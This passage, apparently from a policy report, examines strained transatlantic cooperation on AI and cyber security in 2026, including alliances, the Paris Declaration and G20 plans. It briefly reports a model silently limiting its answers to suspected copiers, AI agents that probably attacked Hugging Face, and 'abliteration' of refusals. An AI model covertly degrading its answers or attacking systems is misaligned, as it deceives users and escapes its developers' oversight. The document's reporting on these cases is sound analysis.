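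In its December 2025 assessment, Danish military intelligence warned that the United States was using tariff threats to get its way and no longer ruled out force, even against allies. But it did not treat the United States as an enemy like Russia, so the article overstates this example when it claims that the agency has designated the United States a security threat alongside China and Russia.

American officials also have reason to be cautious. Fair Observer's *Europe's Split With Washington Is Growing* (2026) reports that Russia penetrated Austria's domestic intelligence agency so thoroughly that the government disbanded it. An American officer who sends a list of unpatched flaws to 30 allied capitals has to consider whether the least secure of them could expose it.

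Europeans now share with one another some of the intelligence they withhold from Washington. The Dutch service heads said that a group including Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the Scandinavian countries had begun to exchange more information, some of it raw data, because of Russia's war in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) also describes a trend towards greater autonomy among American allies. The European group may make up for much of the loss of intelligence on Russian hacking. It would help less with a warning about an American company's AI agent, because the relevant logs are in the United States.

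### Greenland, tariffs and who pays for defence

In January 2026 President Trump renewed his push to take control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, including Britain, France and Germany. While the threat stood, the European Parliament suspended its work on the 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States. Trump dropped the threat later that month.

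That deal includes a commitment to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, which would let each side accept the other's security checks on products. Engineers and regulators could have negotiated this separately, but because it is part of a trade deal, a dispute over an Arctic island can disrupt it. No public evidence shows that the suspension delayed the cyber talks, but that summer the two sides were still only committed to pursuing an agreement.

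Linking cyber security to other issues in negotiations can sometimes help. The threat of American sanctions probably made Xi Jinping more willing to promise restraint on commercial hacking in 2015. But allies fix flaws and exchange warnings because both sides benefit, so a government that threatens to withhold this cooperation to win concessions elsewhere also puts its own networks at risk.

Washington's main grievance is that its allies don't pay enough for their own defence. The United States accounts for about 60% of NATO members' combined military spending, though much of that money goes to its forces in Asia and at home. It also funds the CVE catalogue of software flaws, which is used worldwide. Canada has drawn particular criticism. On 24 November 2026 the Pentagon accused it of failing as a credible defence partner, citing its military spending and its review of an order for American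 F-35 fighters, according to Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026).

Canada began reviewing its purchase of American fighters in March 2025, when Trump was imposing tariffs on it and talking of making it the 51st state. Canadian officials worried about depending on the United States for the fighters' software and spare parts. The Pentagon now treats the review as evidence that Canada is unreliable. Canadian purchases of non-American AI systems could produce the same reaction, and the US government might then give Canada less access to American models.

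The United States is also cutting about 200 posts in NATO bodies, mostly by not replacing people when they leave. Defence24's commentary *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO* reports that Americans are leaving about a dozen of the alliance's specialist centres, including one on energy security in Vilnius, and attributes this to Washington's wish that Europe take more responsibility for itself. According to Awesome Capital's *Pentagon said to scale back NATO presence in Europe* (2026), a blog post that relays a Washington Post report, the decision came before Trump's renewed push over Greenland, so the cuts were apparently not punishment for that dispute. Europeans can fund more of these experts themselves, but they would struggle to replace Americans' knowledge of American systems.

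### The argument over European rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China was among them, which suggests that the declaration did not demand much. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Washington disliked the references to multilateralism, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson said the text was unclear about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Stronger language on security might have won over Britain but probably not the United States.

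The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European law in his speech at the Paris AI summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. He said that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, forced American companies to censor users, and that European privacy rules imposed unacceptable costs on small companies. Vance left before the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke.

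The complaint about costs has some merit, and both von der Leyen and President Macron promised at the same summit to cut red tape. The complaint about censorship has little to do with cyber risk, because the EU's AI Office doesn't decide what people may say online when it tests whether a model can break into a power company. But the same Commission enforces both laws, so a dispute about one can easily sour discussions of the other.

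The Commission has refused to negotiate over its digital laws. When Trump threatened new tariffs in August 2025 on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. It did promise in the trade deal not to make online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

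Both sides dislike foreign laws that reach into their economies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements an investigation of foreign tax rules that it considers extraterritorial or unfair to American companies. The Dutch make much the same objection to the American bill that would control ASML's sales.

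Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

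Trump has argued that global rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. That worry is reasonable if China would sign such rules and then ignore them, since American companies that did the same would face lawsuits and a free press at home. But Trump doesn't object to all cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though it describes no specific safety mechanism. Governments can warn each other of incidents and fix software flaws without a global regulator, but agreeing on how well every developer must guard its model weights would be much harder.

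### Leaving the cyber bodies

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. Three of them work on cyber and related threats, according to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), in Helsinki | Helps EU and NATO members prepare for cyberattacks combined with disinformation or sabotage |
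| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Coordinates training and aid for countries with weak cyber defences |
| Freedom Online Coalition | Coordinates 42 governments' opposition to internet censorship and shutdowns |

The administration gave no separate reasons for leaving each one, but described the organisations on the list in general as redundant, badly run or contrary to American interests. Just Security's article, whose author helped found the Global Forum and later served as its president, suggests that hostility to work on disinformation explains the departure from Hybrid CoE. The article describes the exit from the Global Forum as harder to explain, because the forum placed no limits on what the United States could do. American money had supported the forum's work in the western Balkans, partly to counter Russian influence.

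*America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, is more sympathetic to the administration. It accepts that a government may leave bodies that no longer serve its interests, but argues that Washington should replace the work of those it left, perhaps through a smaller group of trusted partners. It also notes that the United States is still active in the cyber work of Interpol and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

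The Helsinki centre, Hybrid CoE, will probably lose the most from the end of American participation. Hybrid CoE says the United States had taken a full part since the centre opened in 2017. According to a brief by the EU's security institute, EUISS (2026), the centre and exchanges between EU and NATO intelligence services have helped members reach a common view of hybrid threats. Members can still warn one another of an attack, since the centre is not an emergency service, but they will have fewer chances to exchange information with Americans beforehand.

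The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) also lists the International Law Commission, which may one day clarify what a state must do about private hacking from its territory. The commission's members serve as individual experts and can continue without American support. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, could more easily dismiss the conclusions of a body it has renounced.

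### The price of a second system

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run essential digital systems without depending on a foreign government's consent. European governments have begun spending money to increase theirs. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, announced that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from ChapsVision, a French firm. The German Marshall Fund reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service has made a similar change. The European Commission has proposed a "Tech Sovereignty Package", and in its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity it aims to improve Europe's own testing of AI models and secure European access to advanced ones.

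Some of these decisions had causes other than the recent quarrels. The DGSI began using Palantir after the Paris attacks of 2015, and French officials had talked about replacing it with a domestic product long before Trump returned to office. Governments also like to support local companies. American suppliers can fairly call some of this protectionism, particularly when the European product is worse.

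Suppose losing access to the American service would cost a country €500 million, and an equally good national backup would cost €40 million a year. The backup then pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 8%. The table also shows a weaker backup, and one that ten countries share at a total cost of €60 million.

| Backup | Yearly cost per country | Share of the loss it prevents | Worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds |
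|---|---|---|---|
| National, as good as the American service | €40 million | All | 8% |
| National, half as good | €40 million | Half | 16% |
| Shared by ten countries, half as good | €6 million | Half | 2.4% |

Sharing is much cheaper in this example, but each country would then depend on the nine others instead of Washington. A Polish government that was arguing with Paris might not trust a French-run system. If all ten governments insisted on their own systems, they would spend €400 million a year and compete for the same few specialists, whom the EU's AI Office already struggles to hire.

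The extra system still has some use even if nobody cuts off the American one. If an American model finds 70% of the flaws in a program and a European model independently finds 50%, the two together find 85%. In practice they would miss many of the same flaws because developers train them on similar code, but a second search would still catch some that the first missed.

### Why Britain and Japan stay close

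Britain and Japan have strong reasons to avoid a public break with Washington. Britain relies on the United States for the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads and for much of its intelligence. Japan hosts tens of thousands of American troops and relies on American forces to help defend it against China and North Korea. Neither could replace this protection with a European alternative in the next few years.

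Staying close may also have brought earlier access to AI, since British testers and three Japanese banks had Claude Mythos Preview while most European agencies were still waiting for it. Britain and Japan later signed the San Francisco Declaration.

But Japan and Britain do not simply follow Washington. Japan signed the Paris declaration that the United States and Britain rejected, and Britain belongs to the European group that exchanges raw intelligence. These other ties are a sensible hedge, because the June directive and the British institute's missed test in September showed that closeness to Washington does not guarantee access.

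### Cooperation that carried on

American officers kept working with their European counterparts during the disputes of 2026. On 12 January, five days after Trump ordered the withdrawals, American and Polish commanders signed a letter of intent on cyber operations (U.S. European Command's *Securing the Digital Battlefield* (2026)). Later that month, soon after the Greenland tariff threat, U.S. European Command helped run a four-day cyber exercise for 14 nations in Luxembourg (U.S. European Command's *NSPA hosts military Cybersecurity Exercise ‘Cyber Unity 2026’* (2026)).

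In April, Americans joined Finnish and Estonian teams in the Locked Shields exercise, where 16 teams from 40 nations defended simulated power and communications networks against live attacks. An Estonian commander told DVIDS, the American military news service, that years of joint work made cooperation "an almost seamless transition" (*Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26*). In May, Estonian soldiers played the attackers while Americans defended simulated power and rail systems in Tallinn (U.S. Department of War's *Sword 26*). Maryland's National Guard has been Estonia's partner since 1993, and relationships that old depend little on who is president.

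The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint statement on AI on 22 June, while Washington's directive still kept foreign users off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* warns that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agencies also encouraged organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier and respond faster to incidents.

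The five governments could therefore still agree on the danger and on sound advice. But the steps they recommended, such as replacing old systems and restricting who can log in, are ones each organisation takes by itself, and the governments did not promise to share models. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) carries the same text. The agency that rates American models for the US government was therefore urging allied businesses to prepare with AI while another part of that government barred those businesses from two of the best models.

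NATO's annual Cyber Coalition exercise, which ended on 4 December, is a larger example. This year, for the first time in the exercise's nearly twenty years, national teams defended digital copies of their own infrastructure instead of using fictional countries, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying the Financial Times. The scenarios included power failures and stopped trains that would prevent troops from moving.

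Reports of attendance at the 2026 exercise range from about 1,300 people (UNN) to more than 2,000 (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride*, 2026), perhaps because some count remote participants. A year of quarrels had not reduced the number of allies taking part. Twenty-nine of NATO's 32 members took part in 2026, along with five partners, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026). The 2025 exercise, which an American naval officer directed, also had 29 members, with seven partners (natoaktual.cz, relaying the Guardian).

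Head Topics reports that one of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 to 15 minutes, while the other kept control throughout. The Massachusetts National Guard, which has long-standing ties with the Irish military, also contributed to the joint defence.

The exercise is less informative about AI, because its planners left AI out to avoid ethical and security complications. Nobody had to decide whether an ally could use an American model or how to report a runaway agent. A smaller NATO exercise in Poland in June did combine cyberattacks with AI-generated disinformation. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the defenders won narrowly, protecting critical systems in two of three scenarios.

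Joint training and public advice are also among the easiest forms of cooperation to keep up. Officers can arrange them without their leaders' daily attention, and neither requires giving away a scarce AI model or a secret software flaw. Their continuation shows that allied specialists can still work together, but it is weak evidence that governments will share the models and flaws they most want to keep to themselves.

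### What would have failed anyway

Many failures in AI coordination have causes, such as commercial secrecy, that better relations would not remove. On 11 June 2026, shortly before the directive, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can do this. Anthropic would have wanted to protect its product even under a friendlier White House.

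Governments also fail to share information at home. American intelligence sharing with Congress and between federal agencies slowed in Trump's second term, partly because of a turf war between the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*. According to Fair Observer, French agencies failed to tell one another what they knew about the men who attacked Paris in 2015, and Belgium failed to share information with its EU partners.

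Some disagreements predate the present strain. The United States was rejecting AI regulation in international bodies in November 2025, when Xi promoted his proposed global AI organisation at the previous Asia-Pacific summit (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Vance had argued against such regulation in Paris nine months earlier. The US position reflects the country's interest in leading the industry, and it would probably resist global rules even if it were on excellent terms with Europe.

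The table compares what strain added in five cases. The judgements are rough, because nobody can rerun 2026 with friendlier governments.

| Failure | Would it have happened between friendly governments? | What strain added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare breach | Almost certainly, given the company's delay and the agency's slow handling | Nothing visible |
| ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 | Perhaps in part, since access takes time to arrange | An 18-day ban, and possibly more caution afterwards |
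| The British institute's missed test in September | Possibly, since access was voluntary | Uncertain, though the White House reportedly asked companies to delay later models |
| Dutch services withholding intelligence | Much less often | Most of the change |
| The American exit from three cyber bodies | Probably not | Distrust of international bodies, more than any quarrel with one ally |

Strain therefore explains the intelligence cuts much better than it explains the slow warnings. It can also make ordinary bureaucracy worse. Suppose each warning needs approval from four offices, and each office independently approves 95% of them. About 81% of warnings get through. If political tension lowers each office's approval rate to 85%, only about 52% get through.

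Governments can fix part of this without settling disputes such as the one over Greenland. At the 2025 Cyber Coalition exercise, Major Tyler Smith, an American military lawyer, said his colleagues were looking at whether allies could make agreements in advance instead of improvising during an attack. If such an agreement removed two of the four approvals, about 72% of warnings would get through at the strained rate. That would recover roughly two-thirds of the warnings lost to the tension.

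## Which group of countries could lead

The countries that make the strongest AI models are only partly the same as those that supply the chips or those whose networks need protection. The United States could bring these groups together by leading its allies. Middle powers could organise themselves, or the United States and China could agree first and invite others to follow. The United Nations could try to include every country from the start.

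### A coalition led by the United States

In June 2026, five days after Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with the G7 leaders at Evian. According to the German Marshall Fund, the executives called for an American-led coalition to set binding rules and safety standards for frontier AI. Members would get access to advanced models on agreed terms, keep chips from adversaries and work together against AI risks in cyber security, bioterrorism and intelligence. Canada backed the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

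The best argument for this design is that each side has something the other needs. American companies make the models, and allied companies make much of the equipment they depend on. A dependable promise of access to the models would give the Dutch or the Japanese a reason to enforce chip controls that cost their companies money. The German Marshall Fund also suggests a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over AI exports before they escalate. If such a group had existed in June, with a rule that members consult one another before cutting off access, ENISA might have kept its place in the queue for Mythos 5.

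The executives have an interest in the outcome, since a coalition that excluded adversaries would also protect their companies from Chinese competitors. A more serious problem is that the United States, which caused the June dispute, would lead the coalition. The Next Web points out that Washington has shown it will act alone against AI companies it considers a security risk. Binding rules would also have to apply to the United States, which has so far refused even to license its own developers.

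### Middle powers acting together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says middle powers can either each align with a superpower, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access to its models, or coordinate with one another. It accepts that the next leap in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China, but argues that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The American directive demonstrated this nine days after the paper was published on 3 June.

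Coordination would start with the International Network, a ten-member group that has run joint tests of AI models. Chatham House wants the Network to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. Middle powers would also set up groups in which governments and companies exchange warnings, as the cybersecurity industry already does. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private emergency channels, which would be especially useful if talks between Washington and Beijing stalled.

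Middle powers would also bargain with AI companies as a bloc. Suppose five countries each provide 4% of a developer's revenue, and meeting their conditions on testing and access would cost the developer 10% of its revenue. The developer would give up any one of these markets rather than accept the conditions, but it would not give up all five, which together provide 20%. If two members left the bloc, the other three would still provide 12%. If a third accepted a private deal, the remaining two would provide only 8%, too little to bargain with.

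Countries are tempted to deal with Washington on their own, because Britain and Japan have already done well that way. Market power is also useless against an American order. When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the British institute, the companies' revenue in Britain was irrelevant.

Some of this cooperation has begun, though so far it has mostly produced agreements between pairs of countries. Britain's technology secretary said in April that the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

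### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier developers. Neither government would have to worry that its restraint was helping its main competitor. Chatham House notes that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to reopen talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

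The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later. Other governments won some changes, including a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, but India never did, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons but banned them for everyone else. An AI pact that let two countries keep the strongest cyber models would invite the same complaint.

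In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Washington and Beijing similarly want to keep powerful hacking agents from criminals, and neither wants an accident that looks like an attack. Their interests overlap much less on access and repair, not least because of China's rule on reporting unpatched flaws.

The United States and China might also settle matters, including the chip controls that cost allied companies sales, without involving US allies. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States was stripping down the G20's agenda and treating its December summit largely as a setting for a meeting with Xi.

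### A process open to every country

A process open to all countries could reach governments that no smaller group would invite, including some whose territory attackers use, and it would give them a say in the rules. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that countries that neither build AI models nor regulate them effectively would gain the most from international standards but are the least able to insist on them.

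The UN's main forum is the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the Dialogue produce a roadmap in stages, so that governments, companies and researchers know what they are working towards. A separate scientific panel of 40 experts will report each year on AI's risks and opportunities. An agreed account of the evidence would be particularly useful to governments that cannot test models themselves.

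But neither the Dialogue nor the panel can demand a model or enforce a rule. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* values them mainly as a way to build confidence and understanding. It expects them to have little effect as long as the leading AI powers are unwilling to accept meaningful limits.

The Security Council can bind every country. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, without waiting for a treaty to be ratified. Some governments complained that 15 countries were legislating for the rest, and many took years to comply. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the council on AI, the Associated Press reported. A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could require every state to name an office that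 receives warnings, but the United States, China or Russia could veto any resolution that threatened its interests.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November, President Macron followed up the Evian lunch with a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This declaration is separate from the one issued at the 2025 Paris AI summit.

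Six states and ten companies had signed the Paris Call by the evening of 10 November, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, gives the same totals and adds four civil society groups.

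The Government of the Netherlands' page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published that morning, has the full text with a different list. This list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its nine states are the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, so it may be a list of participants.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. No official EU representative participated, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, even though the European Commission is the only major tester with a legal right to demand a model.

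The table separates what the signatories promised to do from what they only acknowledged or agreed to consider.

| Subject | Firm promises | Qualified or exploratory wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | A common framework, with no deadline; the repository "could" hold test protocols and results |
| Developers' duties | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build ways to shut models down | Support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards |
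| Governments' duties | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Recognise the need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders |
| Alerts | Commit in general to sharing information and to early warning | Recognise the value of common incident categories; explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The promise to publish findings could be the most useful for testing. A standard format would have exposed many of the differences in settings that made the Network's own results hard to compare. However, the signatories decide for themselves what is sensitive, so a company could publish a score and withhold the test conditions.

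Developers also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That adds little where compliance is already compulsory, as under the EU's AI Act, or in the United States, where testing is voluntary. The clause on outside evaluators covers only what is "appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably satisfy it with the evaluators they already host.

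The shutdown promise is firmer and covers models in training and internal use, where several of this year's incidents began. But developers can act on it only if they know a model needs to be shut down, and OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The promise also covers only operations the developer controls, so it excludes stolen weights and downloaded models. For open-weight models, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights to remove its trained refusals, but they don't promise any specific action against it.

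The declaration is weakest on alerts. The signatories say serious cyber and control incidents are worth reporting, but set no deadline, form or recipient for the reports. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays the Élysée's account, says they will study a special cooperation mechanism. The declaration itself mentions only exploring whether one would help. If OpenAI had signed the declaration before the Medicare breach, it could have waited just as long to write to Australia without clearly violating its terms.

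The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who also notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. The criticism is fair. A modest limit might have prohibited running a model able to solve AISI's hardest range unless the company could protect the weights from a crime syndicate, the standard for level 3 on the RAND scale. Anthropic's published security target fell slightly short of that level in 2025, so even this rule might have forced a leading developer to spend more on security or wait.

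The declaration would probably also have had fewer signatures if it had included a limit. The missing companies matter less for the promises it does contain, because published test results are useful even if only half the industry publishes them. They would matter a great deal for a limit on the security of model weights, because one careless developer can undo the work of the rest.

### The G20, from Miami to Manchester

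The G20 includes the two AI superpowers and most large economies. Turobov (2025) examined 71 of its official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in its work on AI. That may mean the G20 can keep rivals working together, or only that its diplomats leave out whatever they can't agree on.

In early September 2026 the United States got the participating G20 members to accept the Carolina Principles. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the principles call for existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, discourage new regulatory bodies and ask governments to work with industry in vetting new technology. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that China and Russia agreed to them. The G20 ministers' other text, reproduced in G20 Research Group's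 *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), presents AI mainly as a source of industrial growth.

Leaders are due to adopt the principles at their summit near Miami, which will take place on 14 and 15 December according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The summit is unlikely to produce much on AI security. The American presidency has cut 16 working groups to four tracks and treats AI as a matter of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It also did not invite South Africa, a member, because of a political dispute (Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*).

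Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI safety, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then applied at home (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)).

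That model had successes, such as the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009. The board cannot compel its members, but it reviews how well they apply agreed standards. However, governments had just lost enormous sums in the financial crisis, and most were supervising banks on their own territory. Britain would be asking for rules on companies that are mainly American and Chinese, before a comparable disaster has happened.

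Burnham has since told MPs that any agreement should keep AI under human control, make its risks transparent, have outsiders verify how developers manage them, and spread the technology's benefits. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes a plan in two stages. The first is an agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second is a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One Labour MP called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

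The timetable is the plan's most obvious weakness. Leaders would sign the agreement in Manchester in November 2027, and Burnham thinks action cannot wait that long, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly fivefold between the two summits. Britain could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on the companies' technical standards in the first half of its presidency, since these do not need a leaders' summit.

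### Matching the designs to the tasks

No design suits all six tasks. The ratings below assume that a group's members cooperate in good faith, which is generous to all four.

| Task | Who is indispensable | US-led coalition | Middle powers | US–China core | UN process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer and one capable institute | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Access for defenders | The United States | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
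| Repair | Maintainers and a few governments that pay them | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Warning | The developer and the victim's government | Strong among allies | Partial | Strong between the two | Partial |
| Control of weights and chips | The United States and chip-equipment makers' home countries; China for its own models | Strong for chips | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Verification | Every country whose conduct the agreement limits | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |

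The US-led coalition rates highest because it would include most of the companies and suppliers involved. Its ratings depend heavily on assuming good faith, since a single directive could suspend allied access again. The coalition also could not verify anything in China.

The US–China core would contain the data centres most worth checking, but it gets only a partial rating for verification because the two governments have the most to lose from letting a rival inspect those sites.

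Middle powers do as well as the coalition at repairing software, where they can act without permission. Germany, for example, funds open-source maintenance. A UN process could help poorer countries install the resulting patches, and it could use its directory of contact points to send warnings to countries outside every alliance.

### If Washington stays out

The other countries would lose most in access to models, because the American government can cut off a foreign agency's access whatever the company has promised. Institutes would still test models, but without the companies' cooperation they would have to rely on open-weight ones. These usually trail the frontier by four to seven months, so the institutes would learn about new dangers that much later. Fixing software flaws would suffer much less, since Europe now has a partial backup for the American-funded CVE catalogue.

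Warnings could also work without Washington if allied laws required companies to report directly. Chip controls would be much weaker, because the Netherlands and Japan can restrict chipmaking machines but not the chips that Nvidia sells.

Middle powers have made rules without the United States before. In 1996 Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia did not join. American forces used almost no such mines for decades afterward, though the United States had begun to restrict them before the treaty existed. In 2024 the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. Public pressure from outsiders may therefore influence a great power, but probably not when it thinks its security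 is at stake.

In a more recent example, the United States stayed away from the G20's 2025 Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders still adopted a declaration that addressed AI (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). A year later, the United States held the G20 presidency and was steering the group towards less regulation.

### What might bring Washington in

Allies could make an agreement worth more to the United States. In the earlier example of sharing a model, Washington counted only $500 million of the benefit, and the expected cost was $200 million for each month of lead that a leak would erase. With an eight-month lead, the expected cost is $1.6 billion, so allies would have to offer something worth another $1.1 billion to Washington. That might be stricter chip controls or money to repair software that Americans also use.

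If common security rules for accounts and staff halved the added chance of a leak, the expected cost would fall to $800 million and the shortfall to $300 million. Allies that want access might therefore do better to offer tighter security before they offer money.

Washington has rejected global regulation and new regulatory bodies, but a common form for reporting incidents, sent through existing cyber agencies, would require neither. It would also fit the Carolina Principles, which favour existing institutions. The Paris Declaration also builds on existing arrangements, so American officials could adopt its work on alerts without endorsing the rest.

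American companies may help persuade them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris, and a common form would save both companies work. The United States will also need more warnings from abroad as foreign models improve, since a Chinese or French company's AI agent could one day break into an American hospital.

### Whether small groups grow or divide

Governments are already building several groups at once. Britain has agreements on AI security with Canada and Australia, and in September Burnham announced an AI partnership with the United States. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) describes the Australian agreement. If every pair of the International Network's ten members made a separate agreement, there would be 45, and each might define an incident differently.

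Larger groups can also diverge from one another. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains six days after the Paris meeting. None of them is among the six states on the Paris list of 10 November. The two texts cover different subjects and do not conflict, but a company that operates in both groups of countries could eventually face two sets of security rules. China has its own AI cooperation organisation, which could produce a third set.

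A small group can still grow into a wider one. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, with 16 members, to fight money laundering. The task force published 40 recommendations the following year, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, partly under pressure. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 places that were not cooperating, which made foreign banks wary of them, and all had reformed enough to leave the list by 2006. Small states complained, with some justification, that they were following rules written by others.

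A group of AI powers could apply similar pressure by refusing to put copies of model weights in countries with poor security. But the task force had an advantage because most international payments pass through banks in its members' territory. A group without the United States would control few of the weights, and one without China could not stop customers from turning to Chinese models.

Whether the present groups converge will depend partly on routine technical choices. Groups with different members can still use the same incident categories, test settings and security levels, and let outsiders adopt those standards without joining. The UK government coordinates the International Network, whose members include the United States and Japan. Britain and Japan also took part in the Paris meeting and signed the San Francisco Declaration, so they are well placed to propose a common incident form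 to both groups.
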